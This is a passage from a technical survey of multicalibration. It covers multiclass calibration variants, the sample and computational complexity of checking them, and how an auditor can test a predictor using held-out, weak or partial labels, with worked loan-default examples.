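TV(p, q) = ½ · (|p₁ − q₁| + … + |p_k − q_k|),

which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of labels. For the urban borrowers it is ½ · (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.1. With two labels, it is just the gap between the two probabilities of the label 1.

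A limit on total variation also limits the gap for every single label. When there are many labels, a limit on each label's gap puts only a loose limit on total variation. Suppose there are 1,000 labels. Each of the first 500 has an average true probability of 0.0015, each of the rest has 0.0005, and the predictor swaps these two values. Every label is off by only 0.001, but the first 500 together have a true probability of 0.75 and a predicted one of 0.25, so the total variation distance is 0.5.

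Dwork, Lin and colleagues use total variation in their definition of multiaccuracy, which covers groups and any number of labels. As in outcome indistinguishability, they compare real labels with artificial ones drawn from f(x), each taken together with group membership. For a group S, the distance between the two joint distributions is

P(S) · (distance on S) + P(S̄) · (distance on S̄),

where S̄ is everyone outside S, and the distance on a set is the total variation between its average true and predicted distributions. If the rural average is exactly right, the urban error of 0.1 counts as 0.05.

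For the label-by-label version, Gopalan and colleagues note that the number of samples needed grows as 1/α² even as the number of labels increases.

### Three versions of calibration

Calibration compares people who receive the same prediction. With k labels, "the same prediction" can mean the same distribution, the same probability for one label, or the same most likely label with the same probability. Each meaning gives a version of multicalibration, which has to hold for every group S in C:

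- canonical: E[y | f(x) = v, x in S] = v for every distribution v;
- classwise: E[y_ℓ | f_ℓ(x) = u, x in S] = u for every label ℓ and every probability u;
- top-label: E[y_ℓ | f_ℓ(x) = u, ℓ is the most likely label under f, x in S] = u for every ℓ and u.

If S is the whole population, these are the ordinary definitions, which *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) compares. As before, the definitions can allow a tolerance. In the canonical version, for example, the total variation distance between v and the average true distribution in the category can be at most α.

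Classwise multicalibration is k separate yes/no problems, one per label, so the earlier results on intervals and tolerances apply to each. The top-label version is the weakest in one respect, since it places no condition on the less likely labels. If the bank predicts (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for everyone and the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the predictor is perfectly top-label calibrated even though borrowers default four times as often as predicted.

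Many practitioners use an even weaker condition, confidence calibration, which pools all cases with the same highest predicted probability, whatever the label. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, show that this can be misleading. Suppose half of a population has a predicted 60 percent chance of disease 1, and the other half a predicted 60 percent chance of disease 2. The true chances are 20 percent for the first half and 100 percent for the second. Confidence calibration holds because the average of the true chances is 60 percent, but the prediction is wrong for every patient, and the average top-label error is 40 percentage points.

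They found a milder form of this in a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on photographs of ten kinds of object. When its highest probability was between 0.5 and 0.6, it was right about as often as it predicted. But within that interval, it was right about 20 percent of the time when it predicted one class and about 90 percent of the time when it predicted another. Across four classifiers, the top-label error was often two to three times the confidence error. These results are for the whole population, but top-label calibration already resembles multicalibration, because it requires confidence calibration on each of k groups, formed by putting inputs with the same most likely label together.

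A predictor can also pass the classwise test and fail the other two. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains that the classwise test pools everyone with a predicted probability of 0.4 for label 1, including people with the predictions (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6, 0). Label 1 is the most likely label only in the first prediction. If the true probability of label 1 is 0.3 for people with the first prediction and 0.5 for people with the second, and both predictions are equally common, the errors cancel in the classwise test but not in the top-label test.

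### Right for every label, wrong for every distribution

Canonical calibration implies the other versions, since each category for one label's probability is a union of categories for whole distributions. The other versions can be much weaker. Suppose the bank's predictor predicts each of the six orderings of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 equally often.

| Predicted (on time, late, default) | True |
|---|---|
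| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) |
| (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) |
| (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) |

The first three predictions are cyclic shifts of one another, and the true distribution differs from each by (+0.1, −0.1, 0). For the other three, it differs by (−0.1, +0.1, 0). Each label is given each predicted probability once in each half of the table, so the errors cancel. For example, among borrowers with a predicted 0.2 for repaying on time, the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.2. The predictions are exactly classwise calibrated and exactly top-label calibrated, yet all six distributions are wrong, each by a total variation distance of 0.1.

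Groups can reveal the error. If C contains the group of borrowers who receive the first three predictions, the classwise condition fails on that group, because the predicted probability of repaying on time is always 0.1 too low there. This group is allowed because the predictions that define it depend only on x.

With four or more labels, classwise calibration also doesn't guarantee calibration for simple combinations of labels. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum describe a user who adds the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" to get the probability that an image shows either one. In the following example, the four predictions are equally common.

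| Predicted (cat, dog, car, ship) | True | Cat or dog, predicted | Cat or dog, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.5, 0, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

All four labels are exactly calibrated, but the sum ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 while the true value is always 0.6. A higher sum therefore doesn't mean that an image is more likely to show a cat or a dog.

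### Too many categories

Canonical calibration would rule out both examples, but it needs a category for every predicted distribution. Intervals solved this problem for two labels. With k labels, the natural counterpart is a grid of distributions whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/m. The number of grid points is the binomial coefficient

C(m + k − 1, k − 1).

With steps of 0.1 (m = 10), the grid has 11 points for two labels, 66 for three and 92,378 for ten. If a group of 100,000 borrowers were spread evenly over the ten-label grid, each point would have about one borrower.

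Even that grid is coarse, because an error of a few hundredths on each of ten labels can add up to a large total variation distance. Dwork, Lin and colleagues show that setting m to (k − 1)/η, rounded up to a whole number, keeps the rounding error below η. For η = 0.1, the grid then has 11 points for two labels, 231 for three and about 1.7 trillion for ten.

The known sample requirements for canonical multicalibration, which does cover groups, grow in a similar way. Gopalan and colleagues' bound contains the factor (k/ε)^(4k), where ε is the error. Dwork, Lin and colleagues reduce this factor to (1/ε)^k and add the logarithm of the number of groups instead of multiplying by it. With k = 10 labels and ε = 0.1, these factors are 10⁸⁰ and 10¹⁰, and even the smaller one is impractically large.

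Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration*, study an online version, in which a forecaster predicts one case at a time and an adversary can choose the outcomes. They condition on the whole predicted distribution within every group. Up to logarithmic factors, an average error of ε takes about

k / ε^(s+2)

rounds, where s is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the true distributions. In the worst case s is k − 1, which for ten labels and ε = 0.1 means a trillion rounds. But if every true distribution is a mixture of the same two distributions, they all lie on a line. Then s = 1, and 10,000 rounds are enough. The forecaster doesn't need to know s or the line in advance. Huang and colleagues also prove that no forecaster can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, so the high cost comes from the problem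 and not from their method.

### Why samples cannot settle the question

Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum prove that checking canonical calibration is hard, even for the whole population without any groups. The large number of categories doesn't prove this by itself, since a cleverer test might avoid looking at them one by one, but their proof rules out such a test. The result holds even if the test only has to accept perfectly calibrated predictors and reject those that are far from every perfectly calibrated predictor, with a probability of at least 2/3 in each case.

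Their proof compares two worlds in which the predictor outputs each distribution in a very large set V equally often. These distributions are well separated, and none puts nearly all its probability on one label.

1. In the first world, nature draws every label afresh from the predicted distribution, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated.
2. In the second world, nature draws one label for each distribution in V, once and for all. Everyone who receives that prediction then has that label, so the predictor is far from calibrated.

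The two worlds produce the same data unless some prediction occurs twice in the sample. A repeat can distinguish them by showing whether people with the same prediction can have different labels. By the birthday paradox, repeats become likely only when the sample size approaches the square root of the size of V. If V has 92,000 members, about as many as the ten-label grid, a sample of 300 people has no repeat about 60 percent of the time.

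For k labels and a distance of α from calibration, V can have at least (c/α)^(k−1) members, where c is a constant. Any valid test therefore needs at least

(c/α)^((k−1)/2)

samples once k is large enough, with a possibly different constant c. The theorem concerns the whole population, but it applies to multicalibration too, because a collection C that contains only the whole population is a special case.

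The result is about judging a given predictor's canonical calibration. If there are no groups, producing a canonically calibrated predictor is as easy as with two labels, since always predicting the population's average distribution gives one.

### Weaker conditions that remain practical

Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum look for a condition between the classwise and canonical ones. They start from weighted calibration, which requires

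|E[w₁(f(x)) · (y₁ − f₁(x)) + … + w_k(f(x)) · (y_k − f_k(x))]| ≤ α

for every list of weight functions in a chosen class, with weights between −1 and 1. Allowing all functions gives canonical calibration. Allowing only one nonzero weight at a time, which depends only on that label's own probability, gives the classwise version. The earlier definition by Gopalan and colleagues also multiplies the expression by c(x) and so covers groups; low-degree multicalibration is the case of polynomial weights, which detect the error in the six orderings only from degree 4. The 2024 paper drops c(x) and deals with the whole population.

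Its main proposal is projected smooth calibration. Each weight must have the form φ(a₁f₁ + … + a_k f_k), where the numbers a_i lie between −1 and 1, and φ, as in smooth multicalibration, never changes by more than its argument does. A weight can therefore use only one number computed from the predicted distribution. Setting a_i to 1 for cat and dog and to 0 for the rest gives a check on the sum of the two probabilities. In the table above, the weight 0.6 − (f_cat + f_dog) on both labels gives an error of

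¼ · 0.2 · 0.2 + ¼ · (−0.2) · (−0.2) = 0.02.

The error in the six orderings is harder to detect. With three labels, any two are the complement of the third, so adding their probabilities reveals no error that the classwise condition misses. But a can also be (1, 0, −1), which gives the difference between the on-time and default probabilities. This difference is distinct for each of the six orderings, and a suitable φ yields an error of at least 0.013.

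If the projected smooth error is small, then for every set of labels, the summed predictions are close to those of some perfectly calibrated yes/no predictor, but the calibrated predictors for different sets may not combine into a single distribution. Checking the condition takes about k^(O(1/α)) samples and steps, which is polynomial in k for any fixed α. This number grows quickly as α shrinks, and the paper proves under standard complexity assumptions that no algorithm can be polynomial in both k and 1/α. Slightly stronger conditions are impractical to check. Allowing weights that jump at a threshold makes the computation intractable, and allowing smooth weights that depend on the whole distribution again requires exponentially many samples.

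Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, instead start from a particular user's gains and losses. The predicted distribution implies an expected payoff for each case. For each interval of expected payoffs, they take the gap between the average expected and actual payoffs and multiply it by the share of cases in the interval. The error is the largest result. Suppose the bank gains 1 if a borrower repays on time, nothing if the payment is late, and loses 1 on a default. In the six orderings, the borrowers with expected payoffs of 0.1 and 0.2 actually yield 0.2 and 0.3 on average. These borrowers make up a third of the population, so the gap of 0.1 gives an error of 0.033. This condition also covers only the population as a whole, and a user with a different payoff needs a separate check.

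In *Defensive Generation*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) again let the weights depend on the individual x as well as the predicted distribution, so the weights can represent groups. In the online setting, they reach an average error of ε after about 1/ε² rounds, for infinite but well-structured classes of weights. In one of their examples, next-word prediction, k is the size of the vocabulary, and the bound doesn't depend explicitly on k when the weights are linear in a numerical summary of the preceding text. Their method avoids this dependence by testing the errors against weights instead of adding up their sizes over a grid of predictions.

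A different way out keeps the grid but counts errors in small categories for less. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓ_p Error*, define the error of label j in category v as its gap multiplied by the category's share of the population. They then combine these errors into

(Σ_v Σ_j error(v, j)^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary sum, which is twice the average total variation distance. As p grows, it approaches the largest single error. It differs from the weighted L_p error described earlier, which raises only the gap to the power p, not the category's share. Bairaktari and Nguyen prove that for every p above 1, a polynomial number of samples is enough to correct any predictor. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number is (2^(1/(p−1)) / ε^(p/(p−1)))², and it depends on k only logarithmically.

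| p | Samples for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | about 10²⁸ |
| 1.5 | 16 million |
| 2 | 40,000 |
| Very large | 100 |

This works because small categories hardly affect the total. If p is very large, a category with a share below ε can't have an error above ε, so at most 1/ε categories can exceed that error. The same property makes the guarantee weak for predictors that use many values. If a predictor spreads the population evenly over the 92,378 points of the ten-label grid and every prediction is completely wrong, its error for p = 2 is still below 0.005. The method also covers only the whole population, not the groups within it.

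None of these conditions has become the accepted replacement for canonical calibration. In 2025, Gopalan and Hu listed efficient and meaningful calibration for many labels as an open question.

### Predicting features of the distribution

When the outcome is a number, such as a patient's days in the hospital, a model can predict a few features of its distribution instead of a probability for every possible value. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies lists of features in which each one depends on those before it, and its results cover groups. Its example is the mean length of stay, then the variance around that mean, then the skewness, which reflects occasional very long stays.

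The features have to be calibrated together, as their example with two deterministic outcomes shows. Suppose two wards are equally large, and every patient stays exactly one day in ward 1 and exactly two days in ward 2. The true variance is 0 within each ward, but the variance across all patients is ¼. If C contains both wards and the whole population, calibration on the wards requires predicting a variance of 0 for every patient, which is wrong for the whole population. No predictor of the variance alone can satisfy all three groups. This can't happen with probabilities, since the true probabilities satisfy multicalibration for every C.

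Predicting the mean along with the variance removes the conflict. The two wards then receive the predictions (1, 0) and (2, 0), which fall into different categories. In general, for a predicted mean m and variance s², the averages of

y − m and (y − m)² − s²

must both be close to zero within each group, among people with the same pair (m, s²). Adding skewness adds a third such expression and a third number to the definition of a category.

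Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number r ≥ 2 of features, reaching a summed error of ε takes about (1/ε)^(r+2) labeled examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, as long as the number of groups is at most polynomial in 1/ε. For mean, variance and skewness, r = 3, so the exponent is 5 and an error of 0.1 takes about 100,000 examples. They report that the exponent for a list of d averages is also d + 2. A single yes/no label has d = 1, which gives an exponent of 3, the rate in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*. A full distribution over stays of 0 to 60 days has 60 free probabilities, which would make the exponent 62.

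The mean, variance and skewness don't fully describe how long patients stay. Two groups of patients can match on all three and still differ in how often a stay exceeds 30 days. If the hospital plans around that frequency, it can make "more than 30 days" a yes/no label and require multicalibration for it directly.

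## Checking the conditions with labelled data

An auditor, such as a regulator checking the bank's software, sees each person's data, prediction and label, but never p*. Averages of labels are reliably close to averages of p* only over many people, so a large part of an audit is making sure every category has enough labels.

### Observable calibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call the label-based version of their definition observable calibration. With the same exemption as before, a predictor is observably α-calibrated on a group S if

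|v − average label in S_v and S′| ≤ α for every v that members of S′ receive.

As before, S′ is the part of S that is not exempt. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that earlier work on calibration as a fairness condition in effect required α = 0. Chance alone makes that unrealistic. If 200 borrowers each have p* = 0.8, exactly 160 of them will repay only about 7 percent of the time.

The link between the two versions is Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent quantities can stray from its expected value. For n independent labels,

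P(average label − average p* ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²),

and the same bound holds in the other direction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues derive the following claim from it. If a predictor is α-calibrated on S, and

α > √(ln(1/ξ) / (2|S|)),

then with probability at least 1 − ξ it is observably 2α-calibrated on S. One α covers the predictor's own error, and the other covers luck. For a group of 400 and ξ = 0.05, α must exceed 0.061, so the claim allows observed gaps of about 0.12.

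The claim's bound uses the size of the group, but the comparison is within categories, which can be much smaller. Suppose 400 people all have p* = 0.5 and receive 400 slightly different predictions near 0.5. The predictions are all close to p*, but each category contains one person, whose outcome is 0 or 1, so every observed gap is about 0.5. A footnote in the paper adds the missing condition that each S_v must be sufficiently large. An auditor should therefore use the number of labels in the category, not in the whole group, in the formula.

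The claim also starts from p* and draws a conclusion about the labels, while an auditor has to reason from the labels to p*. Hoeffding's inequality supports the auditor's inference too, but only for a predictor chosen without seeing these labels. Suppose again that everyone has p* = 0.5, and a developer uses the labels to build a predictor that returns 1 for everyone who repaid and 0 for everyone who defaulted. This predictor is perfectly calibrated on those labels but differs from p* by 0.5 for every person.

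Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use the independence of the labels only to show that label averages stay close to averages of p*, so any model of the labels with a similar bound would also work. Loan repayments can be far from satisfying such a bound. Suppose 10,000 borrowers each have a 0.7 chance of repaying, because there is an even chance of a recession that would lower the repayment rate from 0.9 to 0.5. However many labels the auditor collects from that year, it will find a rate near 0.9 or near 0.5, and a predictor that gives everyone the correct 0.7 will fail either way.

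### Simulations in which p* is known

In a simulation, an auditor can compare predictions with p* directly, without using labels. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes three such simulations, about peer review, loan defaults and an AI system that may be leaking a secret. In each simulation, a fixed rule determines the label from a list of factors, and a written memo includes only some of them. Averaging over the hidden factors gives the exact probability of the label given the memo, such as a 0.123 probability of default for one healthcare company.

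Their main measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the part of a model's logarithmic loss that better predictions could still remove. It is zero only if the predictions equal p*. A constant prediction of the overall default rate is calibrated, but its KL divergence is positive whenever the memos help predict default. A small divergence also limits the multicalibration error for any collection of groups. If each category's gap is weighted by its share of the population, no weighted gap exceeds √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.0002 keeps each one to at most 0.01.

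The simulations also show that noise in sampled labels can inflate the measured error. In the peer review and credit worlds, Dai and colleagues used sampled labels to compute the multicalibration error of the true probabilities, and got a positive number even though the true error is zero. The calculation uses the absolute value of each gap, so noise in either direction counts as error. The measured error is the largest of these gaps, which comes from the category with the most noise. Suppose a perfect predictor gives 0.5 to everyone in 40 separate groups, and the auditor has 40 labels from each. The typical gap between a group's average label and 0.5 is then about 0.06, and the largest of the 40 gaps is usually close to 0.2. An auditor can estimate this noise level by drawing artificial labels from the predicted probabilities and repeating the calculation.

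### The audit step by step

With a fixed list of groups, an audit of multicalibration has six steps.

1. Fix the predictor, the groups, the intervals and the tolerance before looking at any labels.
2. Collect labeled data that the developer did not use to build the predictor.
3. Sort the members of each group into intervals by their predictions. This requires knowing who belongs to which group, which is often a problem in practice.
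4. In each category, compare the average prediction with the average label.
5. Attach an error bar to each difference.
6. Widen the error bars to allow for the number of comparisons.

The offsetting predictor gives 0.9 to urban borrowers from A. The auditor has held-out labels for 40 of these borrowers, 33 of whom repaid. The observed rate is 0.825, so the prediction looks 0.075 too high. The standard error of an average of n labels is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. It is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1/(2√n), or 0.079 for 40 labels. A 95 percent error bar extends about twice that in each direction, so the true gap could be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.23. The labels are therefore compatible with a prediction that is exactly right and with one that is 0.2 too high.

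The sixth step is necessary because an auditor with 4 groups and 10 intervals makes 40 comparisons. With ordinary 95 percent error bars, even a perfect predictor would produce two false alarms on average. The simplest remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one error bar misses is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. This holds even when groups overlap and share labels. To keep every observed gap within 0.05 of the true one, with 95 percent confidence overall, the auditor combines the union bound with Hoeffding's inequality in both directions:

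2 · 40 · e^(−2n · 0.05²) ≤ 0.05,

which gives n ≥ ln(1600)/0.005, or about 1,476 labels per category.

The formula assumes that everyone in a category has the same prediction. With intervals of width 0.1, the difference between prediction and label can vary over a range of 1.1 instead of 1, which raises the number of labels needed to 1,786. However, Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. Under the usual normal approximation, the same correction for 40 comparisons requires about 1,040 labels, and a single uncorrected comparison requires 385.

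The number of labels needed per category grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. An audit with 4 million categories instead of 40 needs 3,779 labels per category, less than three times as many. Getting enough labels in every category is harder. In the bank example, communities A and B together cover everyone, so their 20 categories alone require 20 · 1,476 = 29,520 labels, but the bank has only 800 borrowers. The same labels can also be used for the urban and rural groups if enough of them fall in each of those groups' categories. Checking multiaccuracy takes far fewer labels, since it needs only one comparison per group. Four comparisons need 1,016 labels per group, or 2,032 people in all if half of each community lives in town.

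Rare categories raise the total further if the auditor draws people at random from the whole population. With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, the interval definition exempts only categories with less than 0.5 percent of a group. If a group makes up half the population, its smallest category that counts is 0.25 percent of the population, and collecting 1,476 labels there takes about 590,000 random draws. But the auditor can see group membership and predictions before any outcome is known, and so can pick people at random within the rare categories and collect labels only for them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues likewise treat people's data as easy to get and count only the labels.

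### Passing, failing and too little data

A category fails if its observed gap exceeds the tolerance even after subtracting the error bar. It passes if the gap is within the tolerance even after adding the error bar. Otherwise there is too little data to tell. The predictor fails if any category fails, and passes only if every category that counts passes.

The following table uses a tolerance of 0.05 and error bars for 40 comparisons.

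| Labels in the category | Error bar | Observed gap of 0.01 | Observed gap of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.30 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 400 | 0.10 | Undecided | Undecided |
| 1,476 | 0.05 | Undecided | Fails |
| 5,903 | 0.025 | Passes | Fails |

With 1,476 labels per category, the check can detect large errors, but a predictor will rarely pass because the error bar is as large as the tolerance. With 5,903 labels per category, a perfect predictor passes with 95 percent probability. A predictor whose true gaps are as large as 0.025 needs about 23,600 labels per category to pass with the same probability.

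Auditors who report only significant violations do not distinguish undecided cases from passes. This favors predictors that have had little testing, especially in small groups. With 40 labels, a category can fail only if its observed gap exceeds 0.35.

An audit can also miss large errors in small categories if it weights each category's gap by its share of the population. *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) gives a guarantee for a procedure that checks a listed collection of sets and returns either a violating set, with the direction of its error, or nothing. Its tolerance is absolute, so it multiplies each set's gap by the set's share of the population before comparing it with the threshold. For 40 sets, 10,000 labels and 95 percent confidence, the guarantee requires a threshold above 0.041. A category with 5 percent of the population can then count as a violation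 only if its gap is at least 0.82, even though its roughly 500 labels, examined separately, would give an error bar of 0.09.

### Collections too large to list

With 1,000 yes/no attributes, there are about 660 billion ways to pick four and fix their values. Even with ten intervals for each of these groups, the union bound requires only about 6,600 labels per category. The main obstacle is computing time, because there are too many groups to check one by one. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) notes that verifying the condition for every function in a class may be feasible only if the class is finite, for example a fixed list of sensitive groups.

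The auditor then has to search for a violated group, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that this is a learning problem. They use a weak agnostic learner. Represent each group in C by a function c that is +1 for members and −1 for everyone else. The learner receives people x with numbers z between −1 and 1. If some c in C satisfies

E[c(x) · z] > ρ,

the learner must return a function h, with values between −1 and 1, for which

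E[h(x) · z] > τ,

where τ may be much smaller than ρ. "Agnostic" means that no function in C has to fit the numbers well, and "weak" means that any noticeable correlation will do. The function h doesn't have to come from C.

In an audit of one interval of predictions, z is half the prediction error, (f(x) − y)/2, for people in the interval and 0 for everyone else. The predictor should first be calibrated on the interval as a whole, so that the errors there average to zero. If the members of S in the interval have an average error of g, the nonmembers' errors must then cancel theirs, and E[c(x) · z] equals g times those members' share of the population.

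The offsetting predictor's 400 rural borrowers show how this works. All of them receive 0.3, which is their true average, so the interval passes as a whole. The prediction is 0.1 too low for those from A and 0.1 too high for those from B. With c = +1 for A and −1 for B, the correlation is

¼ · (−0.05) − ¼ · 0.05 = −0.025,

which is the gap of 0.1 times A's share of ¼, with a negative sign. A learner that looks for positive correlations finds it after the auditor flips the sign of z. Running the learner twice per interval, once with each sign, covers all groups in C without listing them.

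The learner may have to detect very small correlations. To catch every violation in groups with at least a share γ of the population, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues set ρ to at most α²λγ/2, which is 0.00005 when α, λ and γ are all 0.1. The learner may also return some h outside C. If fresh labels confirm that h is correlated with the errors, the predictor is systematically wrong, but it may still satisfy the condition on every group in C.

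For some collections, no such shortcut exists. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a fast method for learning multicalibrated predictors on C would also yield a fast weak agnostic learner for C. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the time needed to learn a multicalibrated predictor must therefore grow at least as a fixed power of the number of groups in the worst case. The same limit applies to finding violated groups, because a fast search would make it possible to correct a predictor quickly.

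In practice, auditors can train a standard model, such as a small decision tree, to predict the errors, then test any pattern it finds on fresh labelled data. A pattern that is confirmed there proves a violation, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the condition holds unless the model is guaranteed to find violations when they exist. *Multicalibration Boosting* therefore separates the class of functions that an audit searches from the class on which the condition holds. Much of the earlier work had treated the two as the same.

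A related test works for predictors with several labels. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, draw an artificial label for each held-out person from the predicted distribution, as in outcome indistinguishability. They train a second classifier on part of the data to tell real labels from artificial ones. On the rest, they measure the probability that this classifier gives a higher "artificial" score to a random artificial case than to a random real one. This probability is 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable. For the constant prediction of 0.5 in the bank example, the best possible classifier reaches 0.625 if everyone in the same cell has the same true probability.

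The test has a tolerance, so a predictor doesn't fail for trivial errors. It is meant to measure the distance between f and p* themselves, which is a stricter standard than multicalibration on a given C. With a weak classifier, the test underestimates that distance, so a high score is evidence that the predictor fails, but a score near 0.5 doesn't prove that it passes. With many labels, this problem has no general solution, because Gopalan and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound on the number of samples needed for canonical calibration.

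### Choosing among many predictors

Developers often compare many predictors on the same held-out data and keep the one with the smallest error, so the chosen predictor depends on the labels. The audit remains valid if the error bars hold for all the candidates at once, a property called uniform convergence. For 1,000 candidates, the union bound has to cover 40,000 comparisons instead of 40, which raises the requirement from 1,476 to 2,858 labels per category.

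Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, proved general bounds of this kind, whatever algorithm produced the predictors. They consider only groups with at least a share γ of the population and categories with at least a share ψ of their group. For a finite class H of predictors, they show that about

(1/(ε²γψ)) · ln(|C| · |H| / (δλ))

random labels are enough, up to a constant factor, to bring every observed gap within ε of the true one with probability 1 − δ. The first factor has a simple explanation. The smallest category that counts has a share γψ of the population, and it needs on the order of 1/ε² labels. With ε = 0.05, γ = 0.1 and ψ = 0.05, this factor is 80,000. They also prove that no method can improve on the dependence on ε, γ and ψ.

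For an infinite class, the bound uses the graph dimension, a measure of the class's richness, in place of ln|H|, and it grows with 1/ψ² instead of 1/ψ. The class must still be limited in some way. Shabat and colleagues note that a class containing every possible predictor always includes one with no error on the sample and a very large true error, like the developer's predictor that reproduced the labels. Uniform convergence means that each predictor's observed error is close to its true error, but both can still be large.

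### Estimating the total error

An auditor may want to know the size of the multicalibration error, not just a verdict for each category. Several scores can summarize an audit in one number. For the summed error, the choice between the ordinary and swap versions greatly affects the computation. In October 2026, Okoroafor studied how to estimate both versions for a given predictor with m different values, assuming access to an optimization oracle. This procedure takes people with positive or negative weights and returns the function in C with the largest weighted sum. It is stronger than a weak agnostic learner because it finds the best function, not just a useful one.

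The swap error allows a different group at each predicted value. Estimating it takes two calls to the oracle per value, one to find the largest positive error and one to find the largest negative error. The estimate is the sum, over all predicted values, of whichever error is larger in absolute value. A predictor with 20 values takes 40 calls.

To compute the ordinary error, the auditor has to find the single group with the largest total error across all values, and errors at different values can have opposite signs. On community A, the offsetting predictor is too high at 0.9 and too low at 0.3. The auditor has to flip the sign of one of these errors before adding them, or they will cancel, and which signs to flip depends on the group. Trying every pattern of signs for m values takes 2^m calls, more than a million for 20 values.

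| | Swap error | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, up to constants and logarithms | md/ε² | (d + m)/ε² |
| For m = 20, d = 100, ε = 0.05 | 800,000 | 48,000 |
| Oracle calls for m = 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 |

Here d is the VC dimension of C. The ordinary error therefore takes fewer labels but far more computation.

Okoroafor proves that for some classes this is unavoidable, under a standard assumption in complexity theory that is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Under this assumption, no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in m and d can always estimate the ordinary error to within a certain fixed percentage. This holds even for classes whose optimization oracle runs in linear time. The proof encodes MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two sides with as many links as possible between them. Each node becomes a predicted value, whose sign indicates the node's side.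 Each link becomes three inputs, and the best group corresponds to the links that the split cuts. An accurate estimate of the error could therefore be used to work out how many links the best split cuts, a number that is NP-hard even to approximate closely.

The error can be estimated with less computation by using fewer than 4m fixed sign patterns. Apart from sampling error, the estimate never exceeds the true error and is too low by a factor of at most √m. With m = 20 values, an estimate of 0.02 means that the true error is between 0.02 and 0.09. This explains how learning a multicalibrated predictor can be easier than auditing one, which Okoroafor shows for the same hard classes. A learning algorithm can keep reducing the errors on the fixed patterns until their total, multiplied by √m, is below the target. An auditor has to assess whatever predictor it is given, including one whose estimate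 is below the target but whose true error may be above it.

Despite this result, an audit can pass a predictor whose swap error is small, because the ordinary error is never larger than the swap error. The oracle makes the swap error easy to estimate. The two oracle calls per value also find the category that contributes most to the error. The hard cases are predictors with a large swap error and an ordinary error near the limit.

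### Audits with weak or partial labels

Sometimes an auditor doesn't have a reliable label for each person. A bank might have a file of customers who repaid and a larger file of customers whose outcomes it never recorded. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to audit multicalibration in several such situations. It uses the weighted form, in which a category's error is E[c(x)w(f(x))(y − f(x))], where c marks the group and w the interval. The label y affects this error only through the average of c(x)w(f(x))y, which the auditor can estimate from other data.

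In the bank's case, people with label 0 contribute nothing to this average. It therefore equals the overall repayment rate π times the category's share among repayers, and the error is

π · E[c(x)w(f(x)) | y = 1] − E[c(x)w(f(x))f(x)].

The file of repayers supplies the first average and the unlabeled file supplies the second, so the auditor doesn't need to identify any defaulters. For example, the offsetting predictor gives 0.9 to A's urban borrowers. Half of all borrowers repay, and 160 of the 400 repayers are in this category, so the first term is 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.2. The category makes up a quarter of all borrowers, so the second term is 0.25 · 0.9 = 0.225. The difference of −0.025 is the correct error, since the prediction is 0.1 too high for a quarter of the population.

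Two unlabeled files can also be enough if they contain known and different proportions of repayers. Suppose 80 percent of the people in one file repaid and 30 percent in the other, and the category makes up 34 percent of the first file and 19 percent of the second. If a is its share among repayers and b its share among defaulters, then

0.8a + 0.2b = 0.34 and 0.3a + 0.7b = 0.19,

so a = 0.4 and b = 0.1. With the overall repayment rate of 0.5, the category's true rate is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. This assumes that repayers in the two files are alike, and so are defaulters. When the two proportions are close together, the equations become nearly identical and small sampling errors have large effects.

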